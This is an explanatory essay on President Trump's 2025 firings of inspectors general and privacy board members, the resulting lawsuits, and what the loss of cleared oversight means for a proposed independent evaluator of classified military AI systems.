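# The 2025 Removals of Inspectors General and Privacy Board Members, and the Protection of Cleared Oversight

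## What inspectors general and the privacy board do, and why secrecy makes them hard to replace

In January 2025 President Donald Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate US federal agencies from the inside. *Assessing Inspector General Nominees*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a private watchdog group, puts the number at 18. That month Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-seat body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with one member.

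Inspectors general and the privacy board carry out cleared oversight, which is the review of secret government activity by people who hold security clearances but are independent of the programme they review. The 2025 removals raised the legal question of how far Congress can protect these reviewers from the president, and the practical question of who examines a secret programme once they are gone. Anyone who wants an independent body to test military artificial intelligence will face both questions.

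### Inspectors general

Congress created the modern office of inspector general (IG) in the Inspector General Act of 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The Act is now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which covers government organisation. The president appoints the IG of each major department with the Senate's consent, and must choose "without regard to political affiliation", based on integrity and ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigations. An IG works under the general supervision of the agency's head, or of the deputy if the head delegates the task, and of nobody else in the agency. Neither may ordinarily stop an IG from opening or finishing an audit or from issuing a subpoena. The president may remove an IG, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation.

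An IG's value depends on access to records. *Title 5* of the U.S. Code gives an IG the right to timely access to all the agency's records on the programmes under review, and only a statute that expressly mentions the IG can narrow that right. IGs can also take sworn statements, hire their own staff, and subpoena documents from contractors and other outsiders, but they cannot subpoena a federal agency. If an IG's own department withholds a file, the IG can report the refusal to the department's head and then to Congress, but has few other options.

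The budget rules work similarly. An IG's budget request goes through the agency head, but the president's budget must show the original request separately, along with the IG's comments if the IG concludes that the president's figure would substantially inhibit the work. Congress can therefore see a proposed cut to the IG's request before it takes effect, but the procedure does not prevent the cut.

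IGs report to Congress twice a year, and *Title 5* of the U.S. Code leaves the agency head little room to interfere. The head must forward each report within 30 days and may add comments. The reports cover serious problems, recommendations that the agency has not carried out, and any attempt to undermine the IG's independence through budget limits or delayed access. An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must tell the agency head immediately, and the head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the relevant committees of Congress. The head may comment on this report too but has no authority to withhold it. IGs may not publish classified information, but the Act does not permit anyone to keep it from Congress, so a committee can receive a secret finding that is never made public.

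The Defense Department's IG has less freedom than most. When an audit needs information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence, Title 5 of the U.S. Code places the IG under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary may forbid the audit after finding that national security requires it. The IG then has 30 days to notify Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give reasons. The IG therefore has the least independence on the most secret military matters, and the only safeguard is that some members of Congress will hear about it. Employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other intelligence agencies can also bring an "urgent concern" to this IG's office under a separate provision of Title 5.

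### The privacy board

The PCLOB grew out of the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President George W. Bush set up to investigate the attacks of September 11, 2001. In its July 2004 report, the commission argued that the government's new counterterrorism powers called for stronger checks, and it recommended a board within the executive branch to watch over civil liberties. Congress created one that year but placed it in the White House's own organisation, the Executive Office of the President. All five members served at the president's pleasure and under his general supervision, and only the chair and vice chair needed Senate confirmation. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted this history in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a suit brought by two of the members removed that year.

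That version of the board lasted less than three years. White House staff edited its first annual report to Congress without telling the members first. The Washington Post counted more than 200 revisions, including the deletion of a passage about anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials thought might intrude on civil liberties. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned over the edits and told a House subcommittee in July 2007 that independent oversight "simply was not possible" for people the White House treated as its own staff.

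Congress rebuilt the board the following month. It moved the PCLOB out of the White House and made it an independent agency within the executive branch. It required Senate confirmation for every member, set six-year terms, and allowed no party more than three of the five seats. It also deleted the provision that members serve at the president's pleasure, but did not add explicit for-cause protection (a rule that the president may remove members only for stated faults). The courts have since had to decide how that omission affects the president's power to remove members.

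The board's present charter is in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. The chair works full time and the other four members part time, and none may hold another federal post. Before appointing someone from another party, the president must consult that party's leaders in Congress. The board needs a quorum of three members to act officially. The board's *History and Mission* page describes the terms as staggered, which should keep any one president from filling every seat at once. Since a 2022 amendment, however, each term has run from the member's own appointment, so the spacing depends on when presidents and the Senate fill vacancies.

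Congress gave this board wide access to information but no power to halt a programme or order an agency to change one. The board may see relevant records of any executive agency, including classified ones, and interview any federal employee. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board takes the matter to the agency's head, who must by law provide what the board needs. To get documents from a private company, the board must ask the Attorney General for a subpoena, and the Attorney General may decline with a written explanation. Since 2015 the board has had no right to information about covert action, meaning secret operations that the United States does not acknowledge. The board can advise, testify and publish. It reports to Congress and the president at least twice a year, in unclassified form as far as possible, with a classified annex where necessary.

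Persuasion has sometimes been enough to change policy. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, senators from both parties asked the board to examine the NSA's collection of records of most Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. In 2014 the board concluded that the programme seriously invaded privacy and produced little valuable intelligence, and recommended ending it. Congress did so in 2015. This account comes from a court brief that Eleven Members of Congress (2025) filed in support of the removed board members, so it argues for one side. The board was also not the only influence, since a commission appointed by President Obama had reviewed the subject too. But senators cited the board's findings by name in the floor debate.

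### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is a federal agency's decision that a person is trustworthy enough to be eligible for classified information. People cannot apply for one on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), an agency must determine that a job requires access and then sponsor the candidate, and the same agency generally makes the decision after a background investigation. The three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, reflect how much harm a leak could do. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019. In that fiscal year, even the fastest 90 per cent of top secret cases took 172 days on average, so an oversight body that loses its cleared staff will probably be without replacements for months.

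To read a classified document, even someone with a top secret clearance must have a "need to know", meaning duties that require that specific information, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Stricter conditions further limit who can see information about intelligence sources and methods, or about certain highly sensitive projects known as special access programmes. According to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, congressional rules let each congressional office decide whether its staff have a need to know, while the executive branch maintains that the decision belongs to the agency where the information originated. People who lose a clearance can appeal, usually inside the agency that took it away, and courts generally do not review the outcome. The executive branch therefore has a large say in who may inspect its secrets.

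### Who else could look

If a president fires the housing department's IG, reporters can still interview tenants and contractors, economists can analyze published spending data, and people who have lost money can sue and demand documents. None of them has an IG's right to see the department's files, so their findings will be less complete. But they can start without the government's permission, and together they may find a good part of what the IG would have found.

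Outsiders such as reporters and academics mostly cannot begin to investigate a classified programme. A reporter who requests records may receive a reply that neither confirms nor denies that they exist. An academic has no agency to sponsor a clearance. A dismissed official cannot continue the work privately, because people who leave government may not take classified information with them. Courts are better placed because judges can examine secret evidence, but they need someone to bring a case and someone to explain the programme. In a 2019 surveillance case, a federal appeals court had to describe how agencies use Section 702, the law under which they collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Many of the procedures were still highly classified, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the appeals judges drew much of their account from a PCLOB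 report. Foreign governments have also relied on the board. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, said in Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) that American negotiators had often cited the board to European officials as evidence of independent checks on US surveillance.

Congress is the strongest candidate to take over this oversight, because its intelligence committees have cleared staff and its members need no clearance. Yet the Members of Congress who wrote to the court argued that they could not do the board's job. The executive branch sometimes briefs only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders of the two chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees), as it did with the warrantless surveillance programme that followed the September 11 attacks. Those eight cannot then discuss the matter with staff, lawyers or most colleagues.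 The committees must also supervise 18 intelligence organisations, including their budgets and personnel, and seldom publish detailed studies of a single programme. Because the board is part of the executive branch, it can see internal deliberations that agencies would try to keep from Congress.

One episode supports them. Over several years the board examined counterterrorism activities that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) conducted under a presidential order, outside the main surveillance statute. Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote in 2021 that the nature and full extent of the CIA's collection had been "withheld even from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence" until the board delivered its report. Both senators also signed the 2025 brief, so they are not neutral about the board, but as members of that committee they could know what it had received. At their request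 the CIA declassified parts of the board's work. The board's staff had recommended that CIA officers write down a justification whenever they searched the data for information about Americans, so that auditors could check the searches later. The senators would not have known to ask for this change without the board's report. In 2022 Wyden asked the CIA's director in a public hearing to adopt the recommendation, and a year later the director testified that the agency had done so.

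Leaks are only a partial substitute for cleared oversight. Snowden, not the board, exposed the phone-records programme, which a secret surveillance court had approved. But a leaker risks prison and releases whatever documents are within reach. The senators who read about the programme in the newspapers still needed a cleared body to tell them whether it had produced anything useful.

### A cleared evaluator for military AI

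A cleared AI evaluator is a body, existing or proposed, whose cleared staff test or review military AI systems independently of those who build and use them. The argument for having one is based on the same problem of access. Outside researchers can test a commercial chatbot by opening an account, but they cannot do this with a system that runs on a classified network, works with intelligence reports or targeting data, and operates under secret rules. The developer wants to keep its contract and the military unit wants a working tool, so neither has much reason to look for failures.

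Such an evaluator would need more from its hosts than the PCLOB does. The board reads files and interviews people, but an evaluator of an AI system has to run it on realistic data, in the configuration the military uses, and test it again when the developer changes the model. After a gap of six months, the board's files will usually still be there, but the evaluator could find a different system in use.

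The Defense Department's IG could take on some of this today. But software that helps plan operations or sort intelligence falls within the categories in which the Secretary of Defense may stop an audit. That is a good reason both to consider a separate body and to ask how it would survive a Secretary or president who did not want it.

The government can disable a watchdog without repealing the law that created it. The president can remove the people who run it. A board loses its quorum if firings, resignations or expired terms leave too many seats vacant. Congress can cut the watchdog's funds, or the White House budget office can delay releasing money that Congress has already approved. A more compliant successor, permanent or temporary, can take over the post. The agency under review can also stop letting the watchdog see its files, even if everyone there keeps their job.

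## How 17 inspectors general were fired despite a notice rule

When President Trump fired 17 inspectors general in January 2025, he gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge later called the violation "obvious" but declined to reinstate any of them.

### The notice rule

Congress has regulated only the procedure for removing an IG, never the grounds, and at first it relied mostly on custom. Ronald Reagan fired 16 IGs when he took office in 1981, then reinstated five after members of both parties objected. From 1989 until 2025, every new president, including Trump in his first term, kept the IGs he inherited. This history comes from the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Storch, Missal, Grimm and colleagues, 2025), which eight of the fired IGs filed to begin their lawsuit.

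The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 introduced the waiting period by requiring the president to give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing an IG at least 30 days ahead. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted time for "an appropriate dialogue with Congress" if members suspected a political motive. The IG would stay in post during that time while members tried to change the president's mind, but the removal would go ahead if they failed.

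Trump tested the rule in 2020, when he dismissed two Senate-confirmed IGs, one of them at the State Department. Both had handled matters that led to his first impeachment. He gave the 30 days' notice each time, but the only reason he offered was a general loss of confidence. Members of both parties asked for specifics, and he rebuffed them, according to The Washington Times (2025). The 2008 Act required "reasons" but didn't specify how detailed they had to be, so he could fairly argue that he had complied.

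Congress responded with the Securing Inspector General Independence Act of 2022, which passed both houses by large margins. The president must now write to Congress "not later than 30 days before the removal" with the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", so citing a loss of confidence alone would no longer be enough.

The 2022 Act also made it harder for a president to avoid the waiting period by putting an IG on leave the same day the notice is sent. During the 30 days, the president may place the IG on leave only after finding that the IG's presence in the workplace poses a threat, and must report the basis for that finding to Congress. The permitted grounds include danger to other people, destruction of evidence, damage to government property, and jeopardy to "legitimate Government interests", a phrase vague enough to give a determined president some leeway.

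President Biden used the amended procedure in 2024 to remove the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board. An inquiry by the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the IGs' coordinating body, had found misconduct, and Biden gave Congress his reasons a month in advance. A president with a real complaint about an IG can therefore satisfy the rule without much trouble.

The removal provision sets no penalty for a president who ignores it and does not state whether a firing without notice takes effect. The outcome of the lawsuit would depend largely on those omissions.

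### The firings of 24 January 2025

The emails went out on the evening of Friday, 24 January, four days after the inauguration. They came from either Sergio Gor, the director of the White House personnel office, or his deputy, Trent Morse. Phyllis Fong, who had been the Agriculture Department's IG since 2002, received hers at 7:37 p.m. In two sentences, it terminated her position "due to changing priorities", effective immediately, and thanked her for her service. Neither Gor nor Morse explained which priorities had changed or what that had to do with any particular IG.

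The next day, Trump told reporters that he did not know the IGs, that "some people thought that some were unfair" or were not doing their job, and that such firings were standard. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* also quotes a White House statement calling the IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". Even if remarks to the press could count as notice to Congress, nobody could match these comments to an individual IG.

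Hannibal "Mike" Ware, who chaired CIGIE and was the IG of the Small Business Administration, received one of the emails and wrote back that the removals broke the law and so had no effect. Fong acted on the same view and went to work on Monday as usual. She held several meetings before department employees disconnected her from the computer systems, took her phone and deactivated her badge.

Trump fired the IGs of nearly every large department. Besides those at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration, he removed the IGs of Defense, State, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, Education and Labor, all of whom later sued. The Washington Times also lists Energy, Commerce, Interior, Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development, and a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee report adds the Treasury.

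The heaviest loss for oversight of secret programmes was at the Defense Department. Its IG, Robert Storch, led about 1,865 employees who oversaw a budget of roughly $850 billion. He had previously been IG of the National Security Agency, a post for which Trump had nominated him. The State Department's IG, Cardell Richardson, also had long experience of inspecting classified work, having spent more than six years as IG of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery.

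Trump kept two IGs at cabinet departments. The complaint does not name them, but the list of dismissals leaves only those at Justice and Homeland Security. Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, was still in office and writing to congressional committees in March 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability*. The White House has not publicly explained why its changed priorities affected 13 departments but not these two.

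On 28 January Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Richard Durbin, its senior Democrat, wrote jointly to Trump. They said Congress had received neither the notice nor the case-specific reasons that the law required, and asked him to supply both immediately. Several other members of Congress wrote to urge him to reinstate particular IGs. Eight months later, the judge noted in her ruling that Trump had still not answered the senators.

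Trump also kept removing IGs. A separate *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed that December against the White House budget director, alleges that the administration dismissed others after January, again without the 30 days' notice. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, calculates that Trump has now removed more IGs than all other presidents combined.

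### How many IGs lost their posts

Published counts of the January firings run from 15 to 19. The usual figure of 17 seems to come from an early New York Times report that the White House had notified "as many as 17". Military.com repeated that report in *Trump Firings of Inspectors General Violated Federal Law* (2025). POGO counted 18, as noted earlier. The Senate committee counted 19, and Lawfare repeats that figure in its summary of the committee's report. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank, counted 15 of the 25 Senate-confirmed IGs then serving.

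Much of the difference between the counts probably comes from different definitions. The Senate committee's list includes the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, whom the president appoints without Senate confirmation. Ware was the confirmed IG of one agency and the acting IG of the Social Security Administration, so he counts once on a list of people and twice on a list of offices. A count that includes special and acting IGs will be higher than the Center's.

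Differing definitions do not fully explain the different counts, though. The December complaint refers to 17 Senate-confirmed IGs, while the Center counts 15 in what looks like the same category. "About 17" is a reasonable approximation. The legal question is the same for all of them, because Trump sent Congress no notice about any of them.

### Storch v. Hegseth

Eight of the IGs sued on 12 February 2025 in the federal district court in Washington. Their agencies accounted for more than $5 trillion in annual spending and about 80 per cent of the federal workforce. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, was a defendant in the case, Storch v. Hegseth.

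The eight did not dispute that Trump could remove them, but argued that a removal without notice and reasons was void. On that view they were still IGs, and their agencies were unlawfully locking them out. They asked for a declaration to that effect, back pay, and an order that the agency heads stop obstructing them. The order was aimed at agency heads because courts generally will not enjoin a president. The eight asked to stay only "unless and until" Trump removed them by the proper procedure, and the modesty of that request later counted against them.

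On 14 February they asked for emergency relief. Judge Ana Reyes, a Biden appointee, refused to act that day and set a schedule for written arguments.

The government defended the firings on two grounds. Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025) reports its argument that the wording of the statute does not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress before firing an inspector general. That argument would not have justified the January firings, because Trump had not notified Congress at all. The second ground was constitutional. Article II vests the executive power in the president, and the Supreme Court has long read it to include a general power to remove the officials who help exercise that power. If the notice rule intrudes on the removal power, the rule is invalid and Trump was free to ignore it.

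Outsiders filed briefs on both sides. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, and 28 other Senate Democrats argued that the court must reinstate the IGs. Florida supported the government, as did Eric Soskin, even though Trump had fired him as the Transportation Department's IG on the same evening as the others.

Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, objected most strongly to the delay. He pointed out that under the 2022 Act, a president with excellent grounds for firing an IG must still keep that person in office for a month, and usually at work. He considered this worse than a for-cause rule, which at least permits immediate removal when cause exists. He also cited the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The office concluded in 1977 that Congress could not even require a president to report the reasons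 for removing an IG, but suggested in 2019 that such a requirement might be acceptable if it set no deadline and allowed any reason.

A reasonable reply is that the notice rule does not limit the president's reasons for removing an inspector general. It delays the removal by a month, and the exception for workplace threats covers at least some of the urgent cases that worried Soskin. But the rule still keeps someone in office after the president has decided to remove them, and a judge who believes that the removal power is absolute will not care that the delay is short.

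Soskin also identified a difficulty in the IGs' position. Courts have given Congress more freedom to protect inferior officers, who have a supervisor below the president, than principal officers, who answer directly to the president. The eight IGs therefore had reason to stress that their powers were limited and that their agency heads supervised them closely. In their emergency motion, they even called themselves federal employees. Soskin replied that IGs had relied for decades on the opposite view, that an agency head's supervision is only "nominal", because it allowed them to tell a cabinet secretary no. The argument most likely to protect the job in court would therefore weaken it inside the department. Anyone who writes a charter for a new watchdog will have to choose between describing it as closely supervised and describing it as largely independent.

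Reyes signalled her doubts early, asking the IGs on 6 March to explain why the public interest favoured them when, if reinstated, they might serve only 30 days and spend them on administrative leave. Both sides then agreed to skip the preliminary stage and argue over a permanent order. At the hearing on 27 March she questioned whether reinstatement made practical sense, although Law360 reported that she was also open to the argument that the president must follow the procedure. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, adds that she was uneasy about letting Trump break the law without consequence.

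She took six months to decide. Meanwhile, the IGs' lawyers sent the court several notices of recent developments, as Trump nominated people to some of the posts their clients still claimed to hold.

### Why the judge refused reinstatement

Reyes denied the injunction on 24 September 2025, but she wrote in her ruling, "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious" (quoted in CBS News, *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*).

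To get an injunction, a plaintiff must show both that the defendant has broken the law and that the harm is irreparable, meaning that money or a later judgment cannot put it right. A tenant whose landlord is about to demolish the building needs an order immediately, while an employee whose firm withholds wages can usually collect them at the end of the case.

Reyes found no such harm here, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*. She reasoned that the notice rule entitled the IGs to only 30 more days in office, and that losing 30 days of work was not an irreparable injury. She also reasoned that if she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the notice and the reasons and lawfully remove them a month later. She described the missing notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

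Her finding of a violation did not require anyone to do anything. She assumed, without deciding, that the notice rule was constitutional. She also postponed any decision on the merits of the claims, so the IGs did not get the declaration they had asked for. Mark Lee Greenblatt, the former Interior Department IG, who had not joined the suit, told Government Executive that the court's acknowledgement of a violation still mattered. It probably does matter to the public record.

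The ruling is hard to fault as a forecast of what would have happened to the eight inspectors general. They had conceded that Trump could remove them, and he plainly meant to. By September he had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one. Money could make up for their lost salaries. Seven of them also had a right to return to senior career posts, because nobody had accused them of misconduct or neglect. Soskin had argued that officials in the leading past removal cases sued for their pay rather than their jobs.

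The ruling's weak point is that the judge measured the harm to the inspectors general and not the harm to Congress. The 2008 Act gave Congress a month to object, and Congress lost all of it. An objection can work, as Reagan's five reinstatements show. But Congress was not a plaintiff, and senators took part only as friends of the court, so they had no claim for the judge to weigh. Back pay for Storch or Fong would not restore the month Congress lost.

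Reyes also treated compliance as easy for the president. To remove the eight lawfully, Trump would have had to sign a detailed account of what was wrong with each of them, which senators and reporters could then check. That is easy when an independent inquiry has found misconduct, but when an IG has a clean record, the president must either admit to a political reason or put a doubtful one in writing. Trump could have sent the letters at any point in those eight months and made the demand for reinstatement largely pointless. Perhaps his lawyers did not want to concede that the rule bound him, or perhaps he had no reasons he wished to defend.

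Thirty days in office could also have been useful. An IG with a month's access to files and staff can finish a report, or use the seven-day procedure to alert Congress to a flagrant problem. The 2022 Act bars a president from putting an IG on leave during the notice period without a finding of a threat, so the leave that Reyes mentioned in March would have needed a justification. But the administration might well have made that finding anyway, relying on the vague ground of government interests. Reinstatement would probably have brought only a small benefit.

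Another removal case shows how much can depend on the label "structural". Trump's personnel office fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, by email, also "effective immediately", the day after her office released a report on AI. A district judge refused to keep her in post solely because she had not shown irreparable harm, according to the opinion reproduced in Hall Approved (2025). In September 2025 a divided appeals court disagreed and let her work while her appeal continued. Her office sits within the Library of Congress and advises Congress, so the judges could see a president interfering with another branch. IGs also report to Congress, but Reyes gave weight to the fact that they work inside executive departments.

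Even a ruling in the IGs' favour might not have lasted. Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"*, criticises the Supreme Court for presuming that the government is irreparably harmed whenever a district court blocks one of its actions. Yaradi traces the idea to 2012 and finds that the Court expanded it in June 2025. Under this presumption, a fired official has to prove irreparable harm but the government does not, which can help the government get an order suspended within weeks. By the time Reyes ruled, the Supreme Court had already let Trump remove officials at four agencies while their lawsuits continued.

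Reyes's reasoning would apply to almost any rule that delays a decision without limiting it, since a court can always find that the person affected lost only the length of the delay. A for-cause rule is harder to evade this way, because a president who has no cause cannot fix the problem by giving notice and waiting. Congress could also have written a consequence into the notice rule, such as that a removal without notice has no effect and that the IG keeps full access until the 30 days have run. The eight IGs asked Reyes to read the first of these provisions into the statute. She might have been more willing to enforce it if Congress had written it, although the constitutional objection would have remained.

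### The claim for back pay

The ruling did not end the IGs' demand for money, which Reyes put on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission commissioner. If Congress cannot restrict the removal of an IG at all, the notice rule is invalid and any claim for pay that depends on it fails. Reyes wrote that the precedents limiting the president's removal power stood "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice".

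The Supreme Court decided the case in June 2026. It held that the president must have the constitutional authority to remove his "subordinates", according to *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026). The IGs continued their suit. The parties filed a joint status report on 13 July, and a week later Reyes set out the next steps towards summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Each side had to request a conference by 3 August and could answer the other's request by 10 August, and the conference would follow in the week of 24 August. When the Clearinghouse last updated its docket, on 22 July, Reyes had not ruled on back pay.

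The amount at stake depends on the emails' legal effect. If they ended the IGs' employment a month too early, each IG is owed about 30 days' salary. If they had no effect, as the eight maintain, the pay could run for much longer, perhaps until Trump properly removes each of them or a confirmed successor takes the post. Either way, the Treasury pays and Trump is not personally liable. The sum is trivial compared with the budgets the IGs were auditing.

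A more recent decision gives the fired inspectors general some encouragement. In July 2025 the government fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years, in an email that cited only Article II and "the laws of the United States". By statute, prosecutors of her rank can be fired only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. On 26 October 2026 District Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the firing was unlawful and granted her back pay, as Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds* reports. A court can therefore still make the government pay for skipping a required procedure, even after the Supreme Court's June decision.

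The IGs cannot rely too heavily on *Comey v. United States Department of Justice et al* (Furman, 2026). Furman explains that the attorney general appoints prosecutors like Comey, and that Congress has more freedom to protect officials whom a department head appoints. But the president appoints the IGs of the major departments, and only he can remove them. Reyes is also free to disagree with a judge in New York. If she accepts Soskin's view that IGs are principal officers, the eight could lose even the 30 days' pay.

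## How privacy board members were removed under a law silent on removal

Congress set a procedure for removing inspectors general but none for removing members of the privacy board. When President Trump dismissed three of the board's four members in January 2025, two of them sued, and the courts had to decide whether the law still limited his power to remove them. A district judge held that the law implicitly protected the members and ordered officials to let them return to work. Six weeks later, an appeals court suspended the order.

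### The removals of January 2025

When Trump took office in January 2025, the board had four members and one vacancy. Three members were Democrats: the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two part-time members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist. Beth Williams was the only Republican. Trump had first nominated both LeBlanc and Felten in 2018.

On the evening of Tuesday, 21 January, Trent Morse of the White House personnel office emailed the Democrats asking them to resign by the close of business on Thursday. Otherwise, he wrote, "your position will be terminated". He gave no reason. According to *Complaint* (LeBlanc and Felten, 2025), Williams told the board's staff on Thursday to stay late to process the removals, but no word came from the White House that night or over the weekend. The government objected that this account of Williams's instructions was hearsay but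 offered no other version, so the judge treated the account as undisputed.

LeBlanc and Felten did not resign, and they kept working until Monday, 27 January. That day Morse told Williams to terminate them, and she had the staff cut off their email and office access. Morse then emailed them at their private addresses to say that their positions had ended the previous Thursday at 5:01 p.m. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the president's official decision, Morse replied, "This email serves as the Presidential action."

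Published accounts disagree about the date of the removals. Some follow Morse's email and the board's press release, which both give 23 January. The court record supports 27 January, because nobody told the members before then that they had lost their posts. The backdating had no effect on the lawsuit, but it could have caused trouble if the board had held a vote on Friday, 24 January.

Franklin's term had expired, and the law allows a member to stay for at most one more year, which for her ended on 29 January. Trump removed her two days before that date, and she did not join the lawsuit, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) noted.

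Her planned departure would have left the board with exactly the three members it needed for a quorum, so the loss of either LeBlanc or Felten would have stopped it from acting officially. Felten's term also expired on 29 January 2025, and his extra year would have run out in January 2026. LeBlanc's term ran until 2028. If Trump had removed nobody, the board could have operated fully for about one more year, and longer only if the Senate confirmed a new member.

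The two men were working on three projects for that year: the board's regular report to Congress, a study of facial recognition in aviation security, and a report on Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, which was due to expire in April 2026.

### The question for the court

LeBlanc and Felten sued on 24 February 2025. The government did not claim it had cause to remove them, so few facts were in dispute. Both sides asked for a quick decision without a trial.

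The statute comes closest to addressing removal when it says that "Each member of the Board shall serve a term of 6 years". Where Congress is silent on removal, American courts presume that whoever appoints an official may also remove that official. In *Severino v. Biden* (2023), the federal appeals court for Washington (the D.C. Circuit) said Congress can displace this presumption either by writing a restriction into the text or by creating an office whose structure and function are incompatible with removal at will. A judge who finds a restriction must then decide whether the Constitution allows it.

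### The case for implied protection

LeBlanc and Felten relied heavily on the board's reconstruction in 2007, arguing that Congress must have meant to change something when it deleted the "pleasure" clause and another that placed the board under the president's general supervision. The government replied that Congress had replaced the whole section, so nobody could infer anything from one missing sentence. That reply is weak, because legislators who rewrite a law still choose what to keep. But the deletion is only limited evidence, because the president has the power to remove his appointees whether or not a statute mentions it.

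The rules on party membership also suggest that the law protects members from removal at will. The president must choose members without regard to political affiliation, and LeBlanc and Felten argued that this rule would be worthless if he could then dismiss every member of the other party. But the law only prevents any party from holding more than three seats. It does not guarantee the other party any seats, so a board consisting of Williams alone complies with the limit.

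The six-year terms also help their case, because a member can remain in office after a president leaves. The staggered terms they also stressed help less, because the statute does not expressly require staggering.

The removed members' best argument was that the board's function implied protection from dismissal at will. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court considered a commission that decided compensation claims from the Second World War. The statute had no removal clause, but the Court inferred that the president could not dismiss commissioners at will, because they could not judge claims freely under that threat. Lower courts later assumed the same protection applied to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission, whose statutes also lack removal clauses.

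The privacy board has to judge the executive branch, although it does not decide claims. In its 2014 report on the NSA's phone records programme, a majority concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis, disagreeing with both the government and the secret surveillance court. A member who expects to be dismissed for such a finding has a reason to soften it.

Peter Swire, a law professor who sat on President Obama's 2013 review group on surveillance, pointed out in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) that courts judge foreign intelligence surveillance by whether it is reasonable in all the circumstances. Because technology and targets change quickly, he argued, somebody has to keep checking, and the board can find classified facts that are otherwise unobtainable. Members of Congress warned in their own brief that a president free to remove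 members could do so until the board lost its quorum, as had happened.

These are good reasons for wanting an independent board. They are weaker evidence that Congress gave its members legal protection in 2007.

### The case against

The government's main precedent was *Parsons v. United States* (1897), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a federal prosecutor before his four-year term ended. Later courts have taken the case to mean that a term of office limits how long an official may serve without a new appointment but does not guarantee the official that much time. LeBlanc and Felten replied that "shall serve" is stronger than the wording in *Parsons*, but another judge had already rejected a similar argument about a different board.

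Congress has also limited removal explicitly in other laws. The law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, allowed the president to remove its director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". When Congress rebuilt the privacy board in detail in 2007, it included no such limit. During the same negotiations, it rejected proposals to give the board its own subpoena power. Congress may therefore have left out a removal clause deliberately, as part of a compromise.

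The 2007 law calls the board an "independent agency", but in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court said that "independent" may mean only that an agency is separate from other parts of the government, not that it is free of the president's control.

The government added that implied protection would lead to an absurd result. Laws that expressly protect officials normally still let the president remove them for misconduct. Protection inferred from silence would have no such exception, so board members would be safer than officials whom Congress had expressly protected. LeBlanc and Felten conceded that a court could read the usual exception into the law, which solves the problem but requires a judge to supply both the protection and its limits.

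Finally, the government pointed to inspectors general, who also conduct oversight and whom the president may remove. The judge thought the comparison misplaced because an inspector general works under the general supervision of an agency head and the board does not. He may have dismissed it too quickly, because Congress was willing to ask inspectors general to criticise the government without giving them secure tenure.

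### Judge Walton's ruling

Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an appointee of George W. Bush, ruled for LeBlanc and Felten on 21 May 2025. He agreed with the government that nothing in the law's text expressly restricted removal, and he thought it especially telling that Congress had revised the law without adding a restriction.

Walton inferred a restriction on removal from the board's structure and function. *Severino* had found no such restriction for a member of the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures. Walton noted that the conference has between 75 and 101 members, about half of them government employees, and that the outside members serve unpaid for three years. The privacy board has five paid experts who may hold no other federal post, and it must report to Congress as well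 as to the president. Removal at will, he wrote, would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee".

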